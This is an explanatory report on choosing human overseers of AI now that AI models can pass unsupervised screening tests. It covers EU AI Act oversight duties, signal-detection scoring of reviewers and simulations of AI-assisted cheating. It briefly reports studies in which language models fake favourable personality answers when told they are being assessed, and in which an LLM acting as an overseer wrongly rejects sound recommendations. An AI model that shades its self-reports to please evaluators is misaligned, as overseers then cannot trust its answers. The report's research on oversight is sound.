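# Selecting human overseers when AI can pass the tests meant to screen them

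## What overseers do and how a selection test is judged

Selecting human overseers is a branch of personnel selection, the practice of choosing among job applicants. An overseer is someone an organization assigns to monitor an AI system or its outputs, or to evaluate AI or make policy about it, and to act when something is wrong. Hospitals, universities, public agencies and AI companies need such people. Employers have long screened applicants with reasoning tests, written exercises and take-home tasks, and current AI models do well on many of these. Whether employers can still use such tests to find good overseers depends on what the job demands and what makes a selection test good.

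### The job

"Oversight" covers quite different kinds of work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because the activity is deliberate, an overseer has to hold the role, with training and a place in the organization, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count as one.

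Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers and illustrate each with a hospital example. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient before the error does harm. Systemic oversight covers many cases, often over days or weeks. A system designer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance, and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts; for example, a compliance officer might order retraining based on patient reports. The layers describe roles, so one person can hold several, and information passes between them. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same fault can correct each report, but has to flag the fault to someone who can change the system.

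Three kinds of overseer correspond fairly closely to these layers. The reviewer of single outputs accepts, corrects or rejects each one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave this job to experts in psychology and computer science. An AI model had graded student tests, and participants had 20 minutes to check its marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, using a printed sample solution. Checking every answer would leave about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to do this, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as working out where the model tended to award points it shouldn't, or concentrating on borderline cases. Even this narrow version of the job therefore involves deciding which outputs to check closely.

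An evaluator of whole systems cares less about any one output. In the hospital example of Gaube and colleagues, a clinical safety officer reads dashboards that summarize the AI tool's false positives and false negatives, and considers how too much or too little treatment would affect patients. Someone who tests a new model before its release does related work, using test results instead of patient records. The hard part is deciding whether a pattern is real and whether the measurements behind it are sound.

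The policy or compliance official decides what the rules require and whether an organization has met them. The clearest example is a hospital compliance officer. An official who drafts AI policy for a government is less directly involved in oversight, and Gaube and colleagues treat legal provisions as part of a wider system of risk control around their three layers. This report still counts such officials as overseers because their decisions determine what reviewers and evaluators must look for.

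What does a person need in order to do any of this well? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that four conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or what follows from it. For a factory robot this may take a stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, the right to disregard the recommendation may be enough.
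- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and a way to reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles might be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and oversight then fails however clever the person is.
- Fitting intentions: the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

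A test of applicants can assess only part of this list. Causal power comes from the employer. Epistemic access depends partly on knowledge and reasoning, which tests can measure, and partly on what the system lets the overseer see. A reasoning test gives little evidence about motives or about attention in the third hour of a shift. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction within monitoring, which requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Better systems can supply the information. Selection can help with noticing and interpreting because people differ in how well they do both, though training and interface design also matter.

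### What the EU AI Act requires of the people assigned

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that these make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. The paper explains that the provider, which develops the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it, while the deployer, which uses the system, must find those people.

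Article 14 sets out the provider's side. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the assigned people can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
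- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, the article requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

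Article 26(2) states the deployer's duty in a single sentence. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. It specifies no qualification, test or minimum accuracy, so employers are legally required to find competent people but can, so far, decide for themselves how to identify them. Article 14 indicates what the competence is for. Someone who cannot interpret the system's output, or who never overrides it, is not providing the oversight the law requires.

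Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in this arrangement. The provider has the duty to make people aware of automation bias, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff as they work, and its causes include individual, motivational and organizational factors that the provider does not control. If they are right, the deployer's choice of overseer matters more than the text of Article 14 suggests.

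As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates in July. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. As of October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, was finished and the rest were in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

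The same regulation softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure it. The regulation left Article 26(2) unchanged, as the reprint of the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms, so the competence requirement for overseers is now stricter than the literacy duty. That requirement applies only to high-risk systems in use. It does not cover people who evaluate models before release or officials who write AI policy, so employers have even less guidance for those roles.

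### How a test selects

An employer uses a selection test to look for some quality in applicants that will show up later as good work. Psychologists call the quality a test is supposed to measure its construct. For overseers, the construct is often judgment, which is the ability to reach sound conclusions where no rule settles the matter, including telling sound work from flawed work. The employer cannot observe judgment directly, so it scores the applicant on a task, such as solving logic puzzles or writing a two-page memo, and infers judgment from the score.

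That inference holds only if the score reflects the construct and the construct matters for the job. A puzzle test may measure reasoning very well but be of little use in hiring for a job whose main difficulty is staying alert. If graders mostly reward fluent prose, a memo exercise may give an inaccurate score even though it calls on the right quality.

Predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and later job performance, is a check on the whole chain. It is usually written *r*. A value of 0 means that the scores carry no linear information about performance, and a value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, which no real test comes near. To estimate *r*, an employer tests applicants, hires some of them, measures how well they work over the following months or years, and correlates the two sets of numbers. This method distorts the estimate because the employer sees job performance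 only for the people it hired. If it hired on the test, they all scored well, and among people with similar scores the correlation tends to look weaker than it would across the whole pool. Researchers correct for this, but the corrections depend on assumptions.

Inconsistent scores also limit a test's validity. If the same applicant would get a very different score on another day, the score cannot predict much.

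How much good does a given *r* do? Express scores and performance in standard deviations from the average applicant, and suppose that performance rises in a straight line with score. Then

average performance of the people hired = *r* × their average test score.

The second factor depends on the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer hires. An employer that takes only the top few from a large pool gets hires with very high average scores, so even a modest *r* yields a real gain. An employer that has to take nearly everybody gains almost nothing from even an excellent test, because the average score of its hires is close to the average of the pool. The formula also shows that the test's value lies in how it ranks applicants, so scores help only to the extent that the people near the top are better than those below them.

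A test's validity depends on who takes it, what it is used to predict, and the conditions under which people take it. A reasoning test with long passages in English may measure mostly reasoning in native speakers but a mix of reasoning and reading speed in others, so the same score means different things for the two groups. A test might predict who will learn a hospital's procedures quickly and be useless for predicting who will overrule a machine whose output sounds confident. If researchers established a test's validity among applicants who worked alone, their figure may not apply to applicants who had help.

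Overseers' job performance, the other side of the correlation, is also hard to measure. When oversight succeeds, it prevents harm, and harm that didn't happen is hard to count. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish what the correct, unbiased outcome would have been. Employers then rely on what they can observe, such as a manager's rating or the number of cases closed. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly. If an employer rated its reviewers by such a target, a test could have high predictive validity and still select people who approve outputs with little scrutiny.

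### Tests that nobody watches

An unsupervised test is one that applicants take remotely with nobody observing them. The research literature calls these tests unproctored, and uses "proctored" for tests observed at a test centre or by camera. Employers adopted unsupervised tests because these tests need no rooms or invigilators, and applicants don't have to travel or take a day off work. An employer can test thousands of people in many countries in a week, before anyone reads an application.

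A statistical reason also follows from the formula above. A cheap test lets the employer consider many more applicants for each post, so it can hire a smaller share of them and gain more from the same *r*. The employer might still be better off even if cheating lowered the test's validity somewhat.

The main weakness of unsupervised tests was always that the employer does not know who, or what, produced the answers. Before capable AI, an applicant who wanted help had to find a knowledgeable friend or a leaked answer key. That took some effort, so employers could partly protect themselves by using the unsupervised test only as a first screen and following it with a supervised stage.

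### Telling flawed work from sound work

Performance is easier to measure in reviewing AI outputs than in most jobs that call for judgment, because a reviewer's decisions can be checked against the truth if somebody knows which outputs were flawed. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They analyse it with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells a signal from background noise. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as gathering cues until the evidence warrants stepping in.

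Here the signal is a flaw. A reviewer who rejects a flawed output scores a hit, and one who accepts it commits a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. Two quantities follow from these rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

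The function z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. So z of one half is zero, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values.

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer tells flawed outputs from sound ones, regardless of their tendency to reject. The second, c, measures response bias, which is how readily the reviewer rejects outputs, whether or not they are flawed.

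The formulas assume that every output gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, which can be stronger or weaker. These impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for sound outputs, and a curve of the same width centred d′ higher for flawed ones. The reviewer rejects an output when the impression exceeds a threshold *k*. The false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve above *k*, so its z value is −*k*. The hit rate is the part of the flawed curve above *k*, so its z value is d′ − *k*. Subtracting the false-alarm z value from the hit z value cancels *k* and leaves d′. Adding the two z values and multiplying by −½ gives c, which equals *k* − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. The reviewer is neutral when c is zero, readier to reject when it is negative, and readier to accept when it is positive.

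If a reviewer rejects flawed and sound outputs at the same rate, d′ is zero, however high or low that rate is. Because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, researchers move extreme rates slightly toward 50% before calculating d′.

Why not just count correct decisions? Write *p* for the share of outputs that are flawed:

accuracy = *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

When flaws are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the second term, so a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it is right nearly all the time but catches no flaws. Accuracy also changes with *p*, so a reviewer with the same habits looks better or worse depending on how good the AI is at the time. Two reviewers can have the same accuracy even though one lets flaws through and the other rejects sound work. Their accuracy can even be equal when one distinguishes good work from bad far better but uses a poorly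 chosen threshold.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, though its overseers were language models, not people. Five models judged recommendations while the researchers varied the account of the checking supposedly behind each one and whether labels showed which option each piece of evidence described. The models caught nearly all the flawed recommendations whether that account was absent or elaborate. But as it grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Judged on accuracy alone, this model would seem to have gotten worse at the task, when it had mainly become more likely to reject recommendations.

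More sensitivity is better in any reviewer, but the best value of c depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed bleed in a brain scan may kill a patient and a false alarm only leads to a second look, the hospital should want a reviewer who leans towards rejecting. An employer can probably shift c after hiring, by explaining those harms or by changing what it rewards. Low sensitivity is likely to be harder to fix, at least where it comes from not understanding the material, so sensitivity is more important to measure before hiring.

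All this requires someone to know which outputs were flawed. A wrong diagnosis may become clear with time. To identify an unfair decision, as Langer and colleagues note, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, and a reviewer can have high sensitivity by one standard and poor sensitivity by another. Evaluators of whole systems and policy officials are even harder to score because they make few decisions, each of them large. An official who writes one rule on AI in hospitals, for example, has made too few decisions to calculate a hit rate, and it may take years to learn whether the rule was right, if anyone ever does.

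## How AI came to pass the tests, and what that does to a ranking

Reasoning tests used to be among the hardest selection tests to fake, because applicants had to demonstrate the ability being tested. On a personality questionnaire, by contrast, anyone can claim to be diligent. AI models removed that protection from reasoning tests in stages, because they became good at some kinds of test well before others.

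### Reasoning and knowledge tests

For *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (2024), Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf gave two OpenAI models a pair of commercial tests in late 2023. Employers use these tests mainly to screen recent graduates. The verbal test has 24 questions, each asking whether a statement is true, false or impossible to judge from a passage. In the sample question, the statement is that every employee is a mentor or has one. This is impossible to judge because the passage gives mentoring rules for team members and department managers but not for team leaders. The numerical test has 20 number series, each with a number missing. The researchers compared the models with real job applicants, 38,896 on the verbal test and 9,253 on the numerical one.

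GPT-4 averaged 19.5 out of 24 on the verbal test, at about the 95th percentile of applicants, but only 6.3 out of 20 on the number series, at about the 12th. GPT-3.5, which was free to use, scored at about the 45th percentile on the verbal test and the 5th on the number series. The researchers then made the numerical test easier by offering multiple-choice answers and moving the gap to the end of each series, but the two models still averaged only the 29th percentile. The choice of model usually mattered more than the wording of the prompt, but the wording could still decide an application. On the verbal test, GPT-4 reached the 91st percentile with a bare question and passed the 99th when the prompt included a worked example, so an employer hiring the top 5% would have rejected an applicant who used the first prompt and hired one who used the second.

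These results, now out of date, suggested that employers could fall back on numerical tests, and Hickman and colleagues thought the best models might already be close to the limit of what larger networks and more data could achieve. OpenAI then released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which it trained to work through problems at length before answering. In a 2025 follow-up, Hickman tried o1 on commercial tests for entry-level professional jobs. According to Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over*, o1 improved impressively on GPT-4, and Hickman concluded that few unsupervised tests, if any, would remain safe from cheating.

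Hickman said that validity "is likely to suffer". Virginia Tech, Hickman's university, goes further and describes such tests as worthless, which a study of model scores cannot establish. The scores show what an applicant could gain by cheating, but the loss of validity also depends on how many applicants cheat and who they are.

AI models have done well on other exams too. *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model* (De Winter, Dodou and Eisma, 2024) reports that an early version of o1 reached the 97.8th percentile on a mathematics exam published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the answers. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) tested 60 models on 30 sample exams for software testers, whose job is to find faults in programs. With a pass mark of 65%, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30, and the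 best open-source model passed 27. The study left out the essay questions in the expert-level exams. Anthropic also had to redesign one of its take-home programming tasks after its models caught up with applicants.

### Judgment, writing and personality

A situational judgment test describes an awkward situation at work and asks which of several responses are best and worst. Employers use these tests to measure qualities that puzzles don't, so they seem closer to what an overseer needs. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people applying to become pilots, a group that tends to do better on these tests than the general population. The test covers twelve teamwork situations, and its answer key, based on the ratings of 109 experts, was not public, so the chatbots could not have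 memorized it. Scores range from −24 to 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten attempts and the applicants averaged 14.2, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. Two of the other chatbots also beat the applicants, and two scored about the same as them.

Models did less well in a newer study. *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, April 2026) tested six free chatbots on the official practice paper for an exam that helps decide which UK doctors get specialty training posts. The chatbots earned between 59% and 71% of the marks. They averaged 80% on questions that asked for the three best actions from a list, but only 57% on questions that asked them to put four or five actions in exact order.

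The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that employers should use ranking questions. Doctors may find those questions harder too. The researchers also gave no credit for near misses, which made their marking harsher than the real exam's. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 reached the 92nd percentile of applicants on an American medical test of the same general kind, where test-takers rate each response separately. The format of the questions probably matters, but nobody has shown that the ranking format favours people over models.

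Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with a human average of 56% in the original studies of those tests.

Written exercises are common in hiring for policy work, but there seems to be no published comparison of models and applicants on one. The nearest evidence is in Latif, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Can OpenAI o1 outperform humans in higher-order cognitive thinking?*, where an early version of o1 averaged 24.3 on a critical-thinking essay test and postgraduates averaged 18.4. A policy memo also requires knowledge of institutions and a sense of what they will accept, so the result only partly applies. Still, graders who reward clear, well-organized argument would probably reward a current model's memo too.

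With personality questionnaires, the main issue is whether a model can work out which answers an employer wants. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gave nine models 50 invented characters to play, each with a known personality. The models answered the same 60 statements twice, once honestly in character and once to make the best possible impression. When they rated each statement separately, all nine shifted strongly towards the desirable answers. The study also paired equally flattering statements and asked the models which one fitted better. Pairing made the shift much smaller, and the scores still largely reflected the characters' known personalities.

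Models may not even need to be told to make a good impression. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, told seven models only that they were taking an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre. Most of them scored lower on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy than when they were promised that nobody would judge them. The shift was weakest and least consistent for psychopathy. People can fake these questionnaires without help, so AI does less new damage to them than to reasoning tests.

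### A hiring questionnaire that every model "failed"

One study appears to contradict all this. Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a questionnaire of the kind technology companies use to screen software engineers, and report in *You Are Rejected!* that every model failed.

The questionnaire tests personality rather than engineering. Applicants rate 216 statements, such as "I need to win", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (very strongly agree). Fu and Shi compared the models' ratings with one set of reference answers that they describe as the company's. Most models agreed too readily with everything, including statements rated low in the reference answers. Their ratings mostly correlated with the reference answers at 0.3 to 0.5.

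But the paper gives no pass mark, so "failed" means only that the answers differed from the key. Two human volunteers with relevant expertise also differed from it, so by this standard the company would have rejected them too. Their correlations with the key were 0.07 and 0.42, and seven of the 12 models did better than both. The best, a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.78 and a typical error of 1.6 points on the nine-point scale, compared with 1.9 and 2.5 for the volunteers.

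The prompt also put the models at a disadvantage, because a model that followed it would miss the keyed answer on some statements. The instruction was to give 8 or 9 to anything about learning or curiosity, but the keyed answer to "I have a strong sense of curiosity" is 4. The recommended range for statements about detail was 6 to 8, but the keyed answer to "I want to ensure details are accurate" is also 4.

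The study supports only the narrow claim that neither a model nor a person can easily guess a company's scoring key if the company keeps it secret and it departs from the usual picture of an ideal employee. It doesn't show that models cannot pass hiring tests, and it didn't really show that in 2025 either. Such a key protects the questionnaire from faking, but it is useful only if the unusual answers it rewards predict good work, and Fu and Shi had no data on job performance.

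### Thirty AI users and fifty posts

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 posts, and some of them could use a model that beats nearly everyone on the screening test. The test has a predictive validity of 0.4, and the employer hires the 50 highest scorers. If everyone works alone, the top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on the test. By the formula for a test's value, they will average 0.4 × 2.06, or about 0.83 standard deviations above the pool's mean in job performance.

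Now suppose 30 applicants of average ability use AI to reach the top score. They take 30 of the 50 posts, and their expected performance is also average, which counts as 0. The other 20 posts go to the best of the 970 honest applicants. These 20 average 2.41 on the test and 0.96 in performance. The average performance of all 50 hires is then (20 × 0.96 + 30 × 0) / 50, or about 0.39. When 3% of applicants use AI this way, the employer loses more than half of the test's benefit. With 50 such users, the honest applicants get no posts, and the employer does no better than by choosing at random.

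The same calculation works for any number of users. If *n* is the number of posts and *k* is the number of AI users, with *k* no larger than *n*, then

average performance of the people hired = *r* × [(*n* − *k*) × *H* + *k* × *A*] / *n*.

Here *H* is the average test score of the honest applicants who still get in, and *A* is the average score the AI users would have earned on their own. In the example, *A* was zero. The table also shows results for users who are one standard deviation more or less able than the honest applicants. Its second column gives the correlation between score and performance across all 1,000 applicants when the users are average. This correlation assumes that the top score is 3.5 standard deviations above the honest applicants' mean, a score almost nobody reaches unaided.

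| AI users | Correlation, all applicants | Hires' performance: average users | Hires' performance: abler users | Hires' performance: weaker users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.53 | −0.11 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The second column changes much less than the third. When 50 average applicants use AI, selection on the test becomes useless, yet the correlation is still 0.31, which many employers would find respectable. This is because the correlation reflects all 1,000 applicants, 950 of whom still have honest scores, while the hiring decision uses only the top 50 scores, all of which are false. An overall validity figure can therefore look acceptable even when the test has stopped working among the top scorers, the only group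 the employer uses it to choose.

The employer's records, which cover only the people it hired, won't reveal the problem quickly either. If those people all have the same top score, the employer can't calculate a correlation.

The loss depends heavily on the users' ability. With 30 abler users, the hires still average 0.63 and the employer loses about a quarter of the gain, but with 30 weaker users it loses over four fifths. The users would do no harm only if their honest scores averaged about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the level of the applicants they push out. Either case is plausible, since people who expect to fail have the most to gain from cheating, while people who are good with new tools may be more likely to think of using one. Hickman adds that people who cheat on a test may not make ideal employees, in which case even abler users could perform worse than *A* suggests.

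Two other assumptions matter. The first is that the model's score passes the employer's cut-off. On the 2023 number-series test, an applicant who copied GPT-4's answers would have landed near the bottom and harmed nobody else. Copying starts to do damage once a model's typical score passes the cut-off, so a modest improvement in models can make it ruinous.

The second assumption is that the employer is very selective. If it uses the test only to remove the weaker half of the 1,000 applicants, the remaining 500 average about 0.32 in expected performance when all scores are honest. Adding 30 average applicants who use AI to get top scores lowers this only to 0.31, a much smaller effect than on a shortlist of 50. The assumed 3% rate of AI use is also low, since an industry survey mentioned by Virginia Tech put it at nearly a third of applicants on high-stakes tests.

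### When AI helps weak applicants most

In the example, a few people jump to the top and everyone else stays put. AI can also damage a ranking when many people use it openly and nobody gets a perfect score, because it can make applicants look more alike.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested this with cover letters. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities applied for entry-level jobs at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The researchers let a random half use the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, and blocked it for the others. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the two groups. The students' incentives included cash prizes and the chance that a recruiter would ask to meet them.

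ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations on average, though the effect was statistically significant only at the 10% level. It helped weak letters most, which narrowed the gap between them and strong ones. Letters at the 10th percentile of quality gained 0.32 standard deviations. For the introductions alone, the gain fell from 0.43 at the 10th percentile to 0.08 at the 90th.

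Even if the strong letters are still better, a ranking becomes less accurate when the differences in quality shrink, because the same amount of grading error distorts it more. Suppose the quality of the letters and the recruiters' error both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between grades and quality is then 0.71. If AI halves the spread in quality but leaves every applicant in the same order, the correlation falls to 0.45. The narrowing in the experiment was much milder, but it came from a model that is very weak by current standards.

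The students' chances of an interview did not change significantly. ChatGPT mostly improved the openings and closings, but recruiters cared most about the section on motivation. That section did not improve significantly, even though students asked for help with it more than with any other part. A written exercise may therefore keep some of its value where the answer depends on things that only the applicant knows. It is doubtful that this still holds for current models, since they write far better than GPT-3.5 and applicants can give them a great deal of personal information.

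In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed some of the letters to 401 recruiters. Those who knew only that some letters involved ChatGPT identified them correctly 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Other recruiters, who were told which letters were AI-assisted, did not mark those letters down, but they graded the best unaided letters 0.24 standard deviations higher and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview. Recruiters evidently valued knowing that an applicant had written a strong letter alone, but they could not tell this from the letter itself.

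## The case that unsupervised tests remain usable

Some test designers think fears about AI cheating are exaggerated. Alan Redman, chief science officer at the recruitment company Clevry, argues in the company's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring ‘overblown’, new research finds* that cheating in recruitment is old and that AI is only the newest tool for it, "much like asking a friend for help in the past." He thinks cheating with AI is much rarer than most people assume, and that better test design and simple deterrents can limit it.

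Psychologists also worried about cheating when employers first put tests online, but later studies mostly found little of it on reasoning tests. Defenders of unsupervised tests add that many applicants still don't use AI during them, that some who do gain nothing, and that a short warning deters others. If they are right, an employer that drops these tests loses a cheap way to consider thousands of people and gets little in return. Clevry sells assessments, which is a reason to check Redman's claim against the evidence.

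### What happened when tests first went online

The usual way to look for cheating is to test the same people at home and under supervision, and see whose scores don't match. Nye, Do and colleagues (2008), in *Two-step testing in employee selection*, did this with 856 job applicants from nine European countries and found no evidence of cheating. If anything, applicants scored higher under supervision. People tend to improve with practice, which could explain the higher scores but could also hide a little cheating.

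Their test measured perceptual speed, the speed at which someone compares simple items such as rows of digits. Asking a friend for help on such a test only slows the applicant down. Glaze also found no sign of wide-scale cheating when applicants and employees took an ability test and then retook it as research participants. Glaze suggested that the tight time limit may have prevented cheating. A time limit protects a test only while getting help takes longer than answering alone, and models now answer many questions in seconds. Perceptual speed also has little to do with the judgment an overseer needs.

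Norrøne and Nordmo (2025), in *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection*, made a more demanding comparison. They studied 537 Norwegian Armed Forces candidates who took two sets of supervised ability tests and one set at home. Because even honest people score differently on different days, the second supervised set shows how much disagreement to expect when nobody can cheat. The home scores agreed with the supervised scores about as well as the two supervised sets agreed with each other. Home scores showed no inflation, and less than 1% of the sample had suspiciously high ones. Five percent of candidates reported technical problems during the home test.

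The study is good evidence that unsupervised reasoning tests worked in a setting where people badly wanted to pass. But it appeared in February 2025, so the candidates almost certainly took the tests before reasoning models such as o1 existed. They also faced supervised tests in the same selection process, and people who expect a supervised test have less reason to cheat at home.

*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of this kind, including the Norwegian one. Five found no difference in average scores between supervised and unsupervised tests. The largest of those five, with about 3,500 British job applicants, found suspicious scores in only 0.3–2.2% of cases. But a Dutch study of 425 applicants found them in 5–12%, which is enough to seriously harm selection if those applicants end up at the top of the ranking.

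The broadest evidence is less reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies with 100,434 participants. Unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher on average, which would put the average unsupervised test-taker at about the 58th percentile of supervised ones. An earlier version of the paper also examined whether people ranked similarly in both settings. In the five small studies with the necessary data, supervised and unsupervised scores correlated at only 0.58. Rankings change somewhat between any two sittings, but Steger and colleagues considered this change large and attributed it to cheating.

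The most useful finding was that the gap between supervised and unsupervised scores was much smaller when the answers were hard to find on the internet. That explains why reasoning tests did so well in the other studies. Search engines could find the answers to knowledge questions, but they were little help with new logic puzzles, whose answers weren't online.

Chatbots remove this protection because they can work out answers that they cannot look up. Scherrer and colleagues make the same point about verbal reasoning, and suggest that researchers ask how easy a test is to cheat on by any means, not just by searching for the answers. They still consider puzzles made of abstract figures hard to cheat on, because the applicant would have to describe the figures to the helper. That argument is also getting weaker, because current models accept images.

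None of these studies compared test scores with later work. Beaty, Nye and colleagues (2011) examined job performance in *Proctored versus unproctored internet tests*, but their meta-analysis covered noncognitive tests, such as personality questionnaires. It can't settle the matter for reasoning tests, because supervision does little to stop people from overstating how diligent they are. A questionnaire could therefore predict job performance equally well at home and at a test centre even if home testing ruined every reasoning test.

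### Making up the loss with more applicants

In 2012 the psychologists Richard Landers and Paul Sackett offered a different defence. They accepted that some people cheat, and used simulations to find when the larger pool of applicants that online tests attract makes up for the cheating. According to Fradera's *Do test cheats matter if you test enough people?* (2013), they varied the share of cheats from zero to 100%, had cheating raise scores by either half or one standard deviation, and in some versions made weaker applicants more likely to cheat.

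When *r* is 0.3, the formula for a test's value gives an employer that hires the top-scoring half of an honest pool people who perform 0.24 standard deviations above the average applicant. NeoAcademic's *Even If Job Applicants Cheat, Online Testing May Still Increase Job Performance* (2012) presents results that start from this case. Doubling the pool raised the figure to 0.32 even with 10% of applicants cheating, but with 50% cheating it fell to about 0.13 despite the larger pool. Under milder assumptions, where cheating adds little to scores and is only slightly more common among weak applicants, doubling the pool fully made up for as many as 70% cheating. Under the harshest assumptions, hiring at random would have been better than using the test.

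The milder assumptions may no longer hold. An average applicant who copied GPT-4's answers on the 2023 verbal test would have gained about 1.6 standard deviations, more than in the simulation's worst case, and later models do better. When AI users get the top scores, enlarging the applicant pool lets them take more of the posts. If the pool in the earlier example doubled to 2,000 and 3% of applicants still used AI, there would be 60 users instead of 30, enough to fill all 50 posts.

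Employers may have little room to enlarge their applicant pools, since the UK's Institute of Student Employers counts 141 applications for each graduate job (ISE, 2026). Fradera also objects on grounds of fairness. An employer can gain on average and still reject honest people who deserved to pass, and higher cut-offs can exclude more applicants from minority groups.

### Applicants' scores since ChatGPT

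If many applicants were getting useful help from AI, average scores should have jumped. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, checked this in large archives of real applicants' scores on two ability tests and a personality test. The changes in scores after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were close to zero and went in different directions. They conclude there is little evidence of large-scale score inflation.

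This is probably the strongest evidence for keeping unsupervised tests, because it comes from real applicants and doesn't depend on anyone admitting to cheating. It makes widespread, effective cheating unlikely during the period studied. If a fifth of applicants had each gained one standard deviation, the average would have risen by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be hard to miss.

However, an average can't rule out a small number of very successful users. Suppose 1% of applicants jump from the middle to a score 3.5 standard deviations above it. The average rises by a negligible 0.035 standard deviations, but in the earlier example they take 10 of the 50 posts and reduce the test's benefit by about a sixth. Changes in who applies could also hide some inflation, for instance if easier applications brought in weaker candidates. And reasoning models didn't appear until nearly two years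 after ChatGPT's release, so before then AI help with numerical tests was often poor.

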